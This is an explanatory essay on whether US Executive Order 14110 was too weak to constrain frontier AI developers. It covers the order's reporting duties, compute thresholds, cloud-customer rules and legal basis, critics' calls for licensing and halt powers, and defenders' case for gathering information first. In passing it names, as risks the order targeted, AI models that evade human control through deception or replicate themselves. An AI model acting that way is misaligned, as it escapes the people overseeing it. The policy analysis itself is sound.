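# Was Executive Order 14110 Too Weak to Constrain Frontier AI Developers?

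## What the order required of frontier AI developers

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main attempt to govern artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, under the title "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of its provisions assigned tasks to federal agencies. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, on subjects from visas to the labelling of AI-generated images. One part, section 4.2, applied to private companies, chiefly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

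The argument about the order is mostly about that section, which made frontier developers tell the government what they were training, how they protected it, and what their safety tests had found. Critics wanted the government to be able to say no. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* recalled on the day of the signing that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a framework, in September 2023, for a federal AI oversight body that could issue licences. Whether the order was too weak depends first on what it demanded, and its text is more precise, and in places odder, than most summaries.

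### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce, within 90 days, to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The duty to report could therefore begin before a model existed, since a company with real plans for a large training run had to disclose them.

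The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model with dangerous potential. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be usable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security or public health. The order gave three examples: a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that enables powerful automated cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents still met the definition if the underlying model could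 help make them.

Companies in this position had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". They had to describe any current or planned training and the physical and cyber protections around it, and state who owned and who possessed the model's weights and how those weights were protected. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Companies also had to share the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous capabilities or flaws, and describe what they had done "to meet safety objectives". Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out that the order never specified those objectives.

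The red-team clause worked in two stages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on testing, and companies would then report results from tests based on that guidance. Until it existed, they had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
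- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and of ways to exploit them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

The words "has conducted" meant that a company that had never tested its model for help with bioweapons had no result to report, and nothing in section 4.2 ordered it to run the test. Press coverage obscured the lack of a testing requirement. Roll Call described NIST as setting the safety tests that companies "must undertake" before release, but the order has NIST write guidelines "to enable developers" to do red-teaming. The second stage arguably assumed that companies would test along NIST's lines, but that is still weaker than ordering them to test.

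The order separately required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed "a potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they were not training a model. In principle, this would tell the government where somebody could train a frontier model even if no developer had yet declared one.

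### The thresholds

A definition based on "serious risk" is hard to apply in advance, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for models and clusters and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It also set interim thresholds. For models, these were compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation counted in arithmetic operations (often abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations).

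The general threshold was 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster compared this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, which took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, or about 1/318 of the threshold. For models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A biological model trained with about a third of GPT-3's computation would have reached it. According to one account of a White House briefing, officials chose the general threshold to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

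A cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in a single datacentre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Morrison Foerster equated this capacity to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, using Nvidia's peak figure for the chip. A cluster of that size could clearly train a model that met the order's reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations. At its theoretical peak, it would perform that many operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs fall well short of the peak and would take longer.

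The definition and the thresholds do not fully match. The reporting duties concerned dual-use foundation models, while the interim thresholds applied to "any model" that exceeded them. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters probably took every such model to be a dual-use foundation model. That reading fits the general threshold better than the biological one, since a model trained on protein sequences may have far fewer than the tens of billions of parameters in the definition and has hardly been trained on "broad data". The interim wording also covers a model that "was trained" with more than the stated computation, though the duty extended to training that a company was only planning. A proper regulation could have fixed both problems, and the interim thresholds were only meant to apply until the Commerce Department set its own conditions.

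### Foreign customers of American clouds

The rest of section 4.2 dealt with foreigners who rent American computing power. The order called the business of renting out servers "Infrastructure as a Service". It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring American providers to report any foreign person who rented their servers to train a large model that could be used for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the provision covered any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster of the size just described.

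Many foreign customers buy through resellers, so the order covered those too. An American provider would have to bar foreign resellers from offering its service unless they reported such training runs to the provider. A second set of regulations, to be proposed within 180 days, would require providers to ensure that foreign resellers verified their foreign customers' identities and recorded their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. Harris and Jaikaran traced the idea to Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which had proposed a "know-your-customer" regime for cloud companies, similar to the checks banks make.

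The order's command was weaker for cloud companies than for developers. It said the Secretary "shall require" reports from developers, but it only told the Secretary to propose regulations for cloud companies, and a proposed regulation binds nobody until an agency makes it final. In any case, these provisions placed no obligations on an American developer that trained its own models in its own datacentre.

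### Where the legal force came from

An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide by an attorney at Congress's research service, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Most orders easily meet this condition because they direct officials who work for the president, but the White House needs a statute to bind a private company.

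No suitable AI statute existed, so the administration had to base section 4.2 on statutes that Congress had passed for other purposes. *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributed the reliance on executive powers to Congress's inability to agree on legislation.

The order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law from 1950 on industry and national defence. Section 705 of the act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before an inquiry,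 the government must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. It must generally keep what it learns confidential if the company so requests. Section 705 also sets penalties for wilful refusal.

An earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated this DPA power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls. When BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. BIS said the government must therefore know how many companies are building such models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether hostile actors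 could disable or manipulate them. It also wanted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities because, it said, the defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use the models to develop weapons.

On this reasoning, the duties are part of a survey of the defence supply base. The order's opening sections instead refer to protecting the public from AI's risks, and lawyers soon asked whether the DPA could be used for so broad a purpose. Section 705 of the DPA lets the government gather information, which largely explains why section 4.2 required developers to provide it.

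The cloud provisions rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets him regulate transactions with a foreign element. It also lets him demand records and "complete information relative to any act or transaction" covered by the law (Brennan Center, 2020). Biden relied on the emergency declared in Executive Order 13694 in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and did not declare a new one for AI. That is why the cloud provisions focus on cyber misuse and foreign persons, and why they could not simply apply to American developers domestically.

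### What the order left out

The order did not require developers to get permission to start a training run, finish it or release the resulting model. They had to report their plans, but there was no waiting period during which officials could object. The order also set no safety standard that a model had to meet. Under section 4.1, NIST was to write "guidelines and best practices" with the aim of promoting consensus standards within the industry. Nor did the order state any consequence for a bad test result. If a company found that its model gave a novice real help with a pathogen, section 4.2 required the company to report that finding and describe any mitigations, but did not require anyone to take further action.

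The provisions of the order that came closest to restricting models only requested advice. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to send the president recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might assist with weapons of mass destruction. The order acknowledged "substantial security risks" from models whose weights anyone can download, including the removal of safeguards, and called for a public consultation and a report. The only passage that anticipated mandatory rules on AI safety and security directed officials to take steps towards mandating guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. These companies mostly use AI rather than develop it, and the passage would not have affected a frontier developer's decision to train or release a model.

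Two clauses in the closing section limited the order further. Agencies had to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it provided no funding of its own. It also created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so an outsider who thought the Commerce Department was ignoring an alarming report could not sue under it.

### From signature to revocation

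The order was in force for less than fifteen months. The dates that matter for frontier developers are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to companies that it has identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, two days before the 90-day deadline.
- 28 January and 27 April 2024: deadlines for proposing the two sets of cloud regulations.
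- 26 July 2024: deadline for NIST's guidelines on red-team testing.
- 11 September 2024: BIS publishes its proposed rule for regular reporting and takes comments until 11 October.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order.

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the AI order in one line of a list of 78 orders and memoranda, with no explanation specific to AI. As Richards noted, a president can generally undo an earlier president's orders, so no vote in Congress was necessary. The revocation did not change the statutes underlying the order. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump reported the revocation and added that the 2015 cyber emergency, the basis for the cloud provisions, "remains in effect".

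## The case that reporting without approval or a power to stop was too weak

Section 4.2 made a developer that found a danger in its own model tell the Commerce Department about it, and then left the developer free to carry on. Critics thought this was far too little. They made their case in pieces, spread over op-eds, press statements and an academic paper, but the pieces add up to a short argument:

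1. Frontier developers themselves say that their models may be dangerous.
2. Competition pushes them to continue anyway.
3. Information about a danger restrains a developer only if somebody can act on it.
4. The order gave nobody a defined power to act on what developers reported.
5. So a developer could report a danger and lawfully proceed.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion needs only the missing power. The claims about danger, competition and information explain why anyone should mind.

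### How well the steps hold up

Developers admit the danger. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, a policy paper from the campaign group Control AI, collected some of their best-known admissions. The heads of the three leading AI companies had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, quoted Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, who called it "kind of crazy" that companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and thought they might be dangerous.

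Most of these remarks concerned systems that did not exist yet, and Miotti himself wrote that frontier models were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. A sceptic might also suspect the companies of exaggerating their products' power. But the critics' argument depends on danger being a serious possibility, not on Amodei's figure being right, and the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model already assumed that possibility.

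*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) made the fullest case about competition. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers alive, wrote this short consensus paper with 22 co-authors. CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts the paper, dates it to 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order. The paper compares AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs, keeping the gains while society deals with the consequences. Safety testing and human oversight are expensive, so a developer that pauses for them risks falling behind one that does not.

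*Science* published a revised version in May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which adds that investment in training state-of-the-art models was tripling every year. That is good evidence that companies were racing to build more capable models, but it does not show that any company had released a model despite warnings from its own tests. This step of the argument was therefore partly a forecast of how companies would behave under pressure.

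Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of voluntary rules for testing and protecting increasingly capable models. According to Miotti, the framework behind such policies let a company break its own rules if the company itself judged that a competitor was creating unacceptable risk. If he read it correctly, even a relatively cautious developer had planned for cases where competition would override its precautions.

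The critics' claim that information restrains a developer only if somebody can act on it is less certain. They could more safely say that information restrains a developer less, and less dependably, when the people who hold it can only make requests. Disclosure often works without a regulator, because customers, investors and journalists respond to what a company discloses. The order's reports could hardly work that way, because they went to the Commerce Department, which generally had to keep them confidential if the company asked. The pressure therefore had to come from officials, who could question a developer or urge it to wait but could not point to a safety rule that it had broken. A company that hoped to sell to the government might well have listened to them anyway.

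Bengio and colleagues had another reason to doubt that reports were enough. Tests at the time could sometimes show that a model had a dangerous capability, but they could not reliably rule one out. A model that failed at a task during testing might manage it in a slightly different setting, or after someone had improved it. A reassuring report was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe, and the order let developers go ahead even after an alarming one.

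The order's text supports the critics' complaint that it included no power to stop developers. Henshall noted that its 63 pages do not specify what happens if a company reports that its model could be dangerous, and Toner called the consequences of a failed test "totally unclear". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had no standard for judging companies' safety precautions and no penalty for inadequate ones, though she told CNBC the day after the signing that the order would let her department judge whether the precautions were enough, and that "we plan to hold these companies accountable". CSIS also asked how the administration would enforce the order, and thought that many of its changes would depend on getting the large companies' buy-in.

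Some analysts believed that the government could use other parts of the Defense Production Act against a dangerous model. If they were right, a developer that reported a danger ran some risk of intervention, but it could not have known in advance what would trigger intervention or what form it would take.

Even so, a company that reported an alarming result and weak safeguards could have released the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. Other laws would still have applied, and a victim might have sued the company.

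### Who made the criticism, and what they welcomed

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit that campaigned for AI safety rules, wrote in DC Journal that the order fell short on "key enforcement measures". He found it odd that the order did not require developers to run red-team tests. He also criticized its lack of minimum standards, which left each developer to decide whether its own safety measures were adequate.

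Green-Lowe's other main objection was that the order would make American cloud companies report sales of computing power to foreign customers but gave the government no way to block them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had trained Falcon 180B, one of the most powerful language models of the time, on computing power rented from Amazon. If anything, Green-Lowe overstated the order's strength, since it did not itself impose even the reporting duty.

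He also objected that the order repeatedly told officials to "consider" an action. He thought the time for considering had passed, since the Obama administration had published a major report on AI's dangers in 2016 and the first Trump administration had told agencies in 2020 to plan how they would regulate AI. Yet he called the order a "thoughtful vision" and said that giving the work on testing to NIST was "an excellent choice".

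Bengio and colleagues made a similar criticism in the May 2024 revision of their paper, which first came out in October 2023, before the order. They cite the order and the European Union's AI Act when arguing that policy should not stop at making companies report "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations" shortly before deployment. The order's tests fit that description, but its reporting duties began earlier, when a company was still planning a training run. They also count the order among governments' "positive steps" and "important initial steps", but conclude that existing plans "fall critically short" of what rapid progress in AI requires.

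These two sources are not fully independent. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, disclosed in it that he had joined the board of the Center for AI Policy in 2024.

Other groups wanted more from the government but did not make quite this argument. Common Dreams (2023) collected campaigners' reactions on the day of the signing. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the order "a vital step" but said the White House's measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called it "a positive step" but warned that it would prove "toothless" if agencies did the bare minimum. She was talking about police surveillance and biased software that deprives people of homes and jobs, so her warning has little bearing on frontier models.

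Law professors' criticism was milder still. Every expert consulted for Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say* called the order a meaningful step forward. Daniel Ho of Stanford said that legislation would be important, and Ifeoma Ajunwa of Emory University wanted stronger enforcement against biased algorithms. Neither complained that the order let developers proceed without permission.

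Not everyone who feared advanced AI attacked the order. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a roundup posted on the forum LessWrong, described the response on "the worried side" as "cautious optimism". It reports that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thought the White House's summary of the order was a good start but did not go far enough. Most of the critics held roughly the same view.

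### What the critics wanted instead

Many of them wanted pre-approval, also called licensing, under which a company may not train or release a model until a public authority permits it. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter to congressional leaders from the youth movement Encode Justice and the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, endorsed such a system on 25 October. The letter backs tiered federal licences similar to those proposed by Blumenthal and Hawley, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. A new oversight body would run the system and refuse to authorise the deployment of an advanced model unless its developer could demonstrate that it was safe and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The letter was published before the order, so it offers an alternative to the order rather than an assessment of it.

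The Center for AI Policy even drafted a bill. The draft would have created a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration", according to *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece in The Federalist.

Altman, the head of the best-known frontier developer, supported licensing, as campaigners did. Boone (2024), in *An Examination of Certain Key Features*, recalled that Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he would form an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take a licence away. This was more control over his own company than the order imposed five months later. At the same hearing, Marcus argued for safety reviews like those that the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines.

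Critics who agreed that reporting was too weak could still disagree widely about what should replace it. Miotti wanted governments to intervene earlier, at the training stage. He proposed a global ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations, except inside a single international research institution. The order's general reporting threshold was a hundred times higher. Henshall cited an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that training GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had taken about a fifth of the order's threshold, which is about twenty times Miotti's limit.

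For certain dangerous systems that his ban would not cover, Miotti wanted developers to show affirmative evidence of safety before building them. Bengio and colleagues developed the same idea in more detail in their revised paper, where they wanted developers to produce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, based on falsifiable claims, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. It identifies possible hazards, describes what the developer has done about them, and explains why the system will not cross certain red lines. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to examine the case, and developers would be liable if their claims turned out to be false.

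The order let a developer proceed with a model that nobody had shown to be safe. A safety-case rule would reverse the burden of proof by requiring the developer to make a convincing argument that the model was safe before proceeding.

The paper also called for independent tests, because a company has reasons not to look too hard at its own product. Outside auditors would have access from the start of development. They could inspect the model's inner workings ("white-box" access) and train it further themselves, which can reveal abilities that the developer's safeguards hide. Section 4.2 gave outsiders no such access. The paper also recommended mandatory whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, so that regulators would not depend on what a company chose to look for.

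Minimum standards were a more modest demand. Green-Lowe wanted them for companies' safety measures. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to require that exceptionally capable future systems be secure against hackers working for a foreign state. The order required developers to describe how they protected their model weights, so a company with poor protection could comply by describing it accurately.

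Legal liability would add a financial reason for developers to be careful. The paper proposed holding them accountable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including harms that foreseeably follow from releasing powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. Liability is easier to administer than licensing because no official has to approve anything. But courts award damages after the harm has happened, and the threat of damages deters much less when the harm would be too large for any company to pay for.

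Finally, they wanted a halt power, the legal authority to order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2023 that governments must be prepared to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". The May 2024 text adds halting deployment. It also proposes requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. The order had its own trigger, the 10^26 threshold, but crossing it only obliged a company to file reports.

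Miotti described how a halt power might work. Regulators would monitor development for signs of danger, raise an alarm if the risk passed an acceptable level, and then order companies to stop a training run or cut off access to a model. They would hold regular drills to learn how long this took. The order provided for some of the monitoring but none of the other steps.

These proposals have a problem that the critics themselves identified. If no test can reliably rule out a dangerous capability, a licensing authority will often have to refuse permission or grant it on weak evidence. Miotti largely accepted refusal, at least until an international institution had learned how to build such systems safely. Bengio and colleagues wanted large safety margins, and they put the burden of proof on developers partly because they doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to test models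 well. But officials who lack that expertise will also struggle to judge a developer's argument that its model is safe. The order's weakness does not by itself show that any of these alternatives would have worked.

### Three versions of the complaint

People who call the order too weak can mean quite different things, and each version calls for different evidence.

Some critics argue that the president should have done more with the powers he had. Green-Lowe admired how the order tried to keep dangerous DNA out of the wrong hands. It called for standards on buying synthetic genetic material, and a laboratory that ignored them would lose federal funding for life sciences. Since so much of biotechnology relies on that funding, he expected few companies to take the risk, and he wanted the administration to find something similarly effective for AI's other dangers. The Center for American Progress's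 *The White House*, part of a longer report on AI written with the legal group Governing for Impact, named the DPA and IEEPA among the powers the White House could use. It concluded that agencies "cannot and should not wait" to use the authority they already had, though it added that each of its ideas needed further vetting.

To prove this version, a critic must name a power that the president held in October 2023, show that it reached frontier developers, and give some reason to think it would have survived in court. The DNA example does not do this, because frontier developers do not depend on federal research grants. Government purchasing is a closer parallel. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that companies would often apply the government's purchasing requirements across the board. But a developer could avoid a purchasing condition by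 not selling to the government, so the condition would not amount to a power to stop that developer.

The administration thought it had already done what it could. Toner, who attended a briefing before the order's release, told Henshall that, according to a senior official, Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all. An official could be expected to say that, but a former general counsel of the Air Force also told Henshall that even compulsory disclosure was a "very aggressive" use of the DPA. The complaint is most persuasive about small omissions. Requiring companies to run the tests whose results they had to report would have been a small addition to the order, if the DPA allowed it, whereas licensing would have required a new regime.

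Others mean that the order was bound to fall short because only Congress could have done more. Weissman's remark about legislation and Toner's comment that the order was "putting the ball in Congress's court" both suggest this view. Biden called for legislation to back up the order, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said on the same day that "executive orders are limited, and the president and I agree we need legislation", as Common Dreams reported.

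A critic who takes this view has to show that no existing statute allowed the president to require approval or order a halt. The order's short life supports a related argument, that a licensing statute would have been harder to undo. Trump revoked the order by including it in a list of rescinded orders, which he could not have done to a statute. Boone's example of how easily presidents undo one another's orders was a 1992 order on federal contracting by George H. W. Bush. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush undid the revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed that in 2009. But Congress would have had to pass a licensing statute, and Schumer called AI legislation "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislatively".

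A critic can't consistently make both complaints about the same measure, since the president either had the power to impose it or didn't. But a critic could apply them to different measures, for instance by saying that Biden should have required tests and Congress should have created licences.

The harshest version of this case is that the order did harm by making people think the problem had been dealt with. Nobody named so far made this charge about the order's treatment of frontier models. Seeley George came nearest when she said that a toothless order could "waste another year of our lives", but she was speaking of other harms. A critic would need to show that some people did less because of the order. For example, members of Congress might have dropped a bill because they thought the White House had dealt with the matter, or developers might have cited their reports as proof of safety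 and cut back on precautions. Congress's failure to legislate after October 2023 is not enough evidence, because it had failed to legislate before then too. Biden and Schumer both presented the order as a reason to pass laws, which is evidence against the charge. The harm is possible, but this version of the case has the least evidence.

The argument continued after Executive Order 14110 ended. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary safety reviews. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' warnings that the new order offered "only performative reassurances" and would change little about how companies released their models. Center for American Progress, however, thought that the administration's use of export controls that same month had turned the voluntary system into "de facto licensing".

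## The case for gathering information before imposing limits

Defenders of the order mostly accept the critics' account of what it left out. They reply that in October 2023 the government did not know enough to set limits, and that requiring developers to report was a way to learn. Officials who run a licensing system have to refuse some applications, and to do that on sound grounds they must know which capabilities are dangerous, how to test a model for them, and how much of a capability is too much. Defenders believe nobody in Washington could have written those criteria at the time.

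### What the government did not know in 2023

Toner, who had called the consequences of a failed test unclear, also summarized the thinking behind the reporting duties. She told Henshall that their "basic philosophy" was that companies had admitted to not understanding their own systems, and the government was replying, "Okay, you have to tell us more, we have to be better informed." She was not speaking for the people who wrote the order, and she was not lenient with the companies. Later that month she helped lead the failed attempt to oust Altman from OpenAI, which Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025) recalled when she became interim head of her think tank.

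Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report, a task the order had given the Commerce Secretary. He called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which were what policymakers really cared about. A crude proxy is acceptable for a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Keeping a harmless model off the market because it crossed the threshold is much harder to defend.

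The tests for dangerous capabilities were also crude. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues explained in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers defined an undesirable behaviour and then tried to elicit it with "bespoke" techniques. They called for tests that were standardised across models, depended less on the tester's judgment, and gave strong evidence of whether a model had a dangerous capability. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

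The paper did sketch how test results might one day decide whether a model could be released. A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions, while nobody should deploy an assistant that can design a new pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself. A harder case was a hypothetical assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person does but produces no novel insights. The paper expressed "significant uncertainty" about it and proposed extra monitoring for perhaps 12 months. A licensing official in 2023 would probably have spent most of their time on models like this.

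### The stages

The defence therefore treats the order as the beginning of a sequence:

1. Developers report their training plans, security measures and test results, so that officials know what exists.
2. Government scientists turn improvised tests into methods that give comparable results across companies.
3. Officials use those methods to write standards, which say what a developer must test for and what it must do about the results.
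4. Congress gives an agency binding powers to enforce the standards, through penalties, licences or both.

This sequence is inferred. The order itself provided only for the reports and for voluntary guidelines and standards, and Biden asked Congress for the rest. Toner also thought that Congress would have to reinforce the measures, since the White House could manage only a "tentative initial version" of them. Not every official talked about stages. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, stressed the order's breadth, comparing AI policy to a decathlon in which "we don't get to pick and choose which events we do", as quoted in Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*.

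Anderljung and colleagues had set out the general idea before Biden signed the order. They wanted regulation to include standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and a way to make companies comply. They thought governments could immediately encourage standards and consider increasing visibility, but should reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested a chance of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They feared that premature rules would reflect a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change, and might even burden research on making AI safer.

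Some of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which had an obvious interest in avoiding premature rules. Even so, according to the paper, self-regulation will probably be insufficient for frontier models. It also discusses licences for developing models as well as for releasing them.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined the reporting stage in more detail in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, while the order was in force. They argued that policymakers who cannot see how a technology is designed and used cannot choose sensible aims for regulating it, let alone build the institutions needed to do so. They cited early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of regulators being caught off guard.

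The critics and the defenders were sometimes the same people. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, co-wrote both of these papers and also the consensus paper by Bengio and colleagues, which found existing plans far too weak. These positions are compatible, because someone can think that reporting should come first and also that a government that stops there has failed.

### Why start with reports

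One reason to start with reporting requirements is that mistakes in them do less harm. If officials set a reporting threshold too low, companies waste some staff time until somebody corrects it, whereas a badly drawn licensing rule could keep useful models from the public for months. This is a good argument about rules that are too strict, but a rule can also be too lax, and if a dangerous model then gets out, nobody can correct the error. Starting with reports does little harm only if such a model is unlikely to appear while the government is still learning. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models of mid-2023 did not yet have the capabilities that worried them, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might.

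Defenders also worry that licensing would entrench large firms. A company with many lawyers can cope with a licence application better than a start-up can, and Altman's enthusiasm for licensing did not ease this worry. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is competent, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. But this seems a weak reason to prefer reports in the order's case, because a licence that applied only above the 10^26 threshold would have spared almost every small firm, at least at first.

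Reporting requirements also gave companies less reason to sue than limits would have. Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force general counsel who called compulsory disclosure an aggressive use of the DPA, told Henshall that developers were unlikely to challenge it, since almost all of them already worked with the government on safety. He thought that using the same law against the developer of an unsafe model would be "a stretch" and might well bring a lawsuit.

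The best reason to gather information first is early warning. Kolt and colleagues noted that the AI Incident Database, run by an industry and non-profit partnership, held more than 2,000 reports of harm that deployed systems had already caused, but did not track near misses or anticipated risks. The order's duties began at the planning stage and training can take several months, so officials could have heard about a model long before the public could use it.

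Officials can use a report to reduce risk even when they can't act against the developer, which partly answers the critics' claim that such a report is useless. If the Commerce Department learned that a coming model was unusually good at designing pathogens, health officials could press the companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully, whatever the developer decided to do. Anderljung and colleagues recommended such screening as a complement to regulating the models. Measures like this would do much less against a model that evaded its developer's control, because there might be no obvious supplier to press or target to protect.

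Early warning also requires a competent recipient. Kolt and colleagues wanted those who receive reports to be able to keep them secure, understand them, act on them and remain impartial. They included "legal authority" to respond, so even in making a careful case for reporting, they did not treat it as sufficient. They also noted that a duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously. The order carried this risk because, at least at first, it did not require the tests. Kolt and colleagues suggested protecting companies from legal liability for what they reported, penalising false reports, and using approved auditors to catch them.

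### What ignorance did not excuse

The argument from ignorance is strong against a full licensing system in 2023, but weaker against more modest measures, because many of them don't require knowing where the limit lies. A government can order a company to test whether its model helps people make bioweapons before deciding what counts as a pass. Anderljung and colleagues, who urged caution about licensing, proposed an initial set of safety standards in the same paper and thought versions of them suitable for the models that existed then. Developers would assess risks, let outside experts examine their models, follow set rules for using the results to decide on release, and monitor the models after release. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on how regulators might move from broad principles to detailed requirements, also lists risk assessments and security measures among the duties that developers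 could face.

An emergency power to stop a model does not need a complete list of dangerous capabilities either. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill released by two members of Congress in June 2026, defined catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Lawyers knew enough in 2023 to write that definition. Applying it would have been difficult, but officials would have had to judge only one alarming model at a time, on the evidence about that model. Whether the president could have created such a power without Congress is a separate question.

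The main objection to this approach is timing. Gathering information first makes sense only if limits follow before the danger arrives. Otherwise it is hard to distinguish from deciding not to regulate. The order set deadlines for surveys and guidelines, but no date or event at which reporting would give way to limits. At the signing, Biden predicted "more technological change in the next 10, maybe the next five years" than in the previous 50, according to Texas Public Radio (2023). Change that fast is a good reason to start collecting information immediately, and an equally good reason not to leave limits to a Congress that had no bill ready to pass.

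### What the states did next

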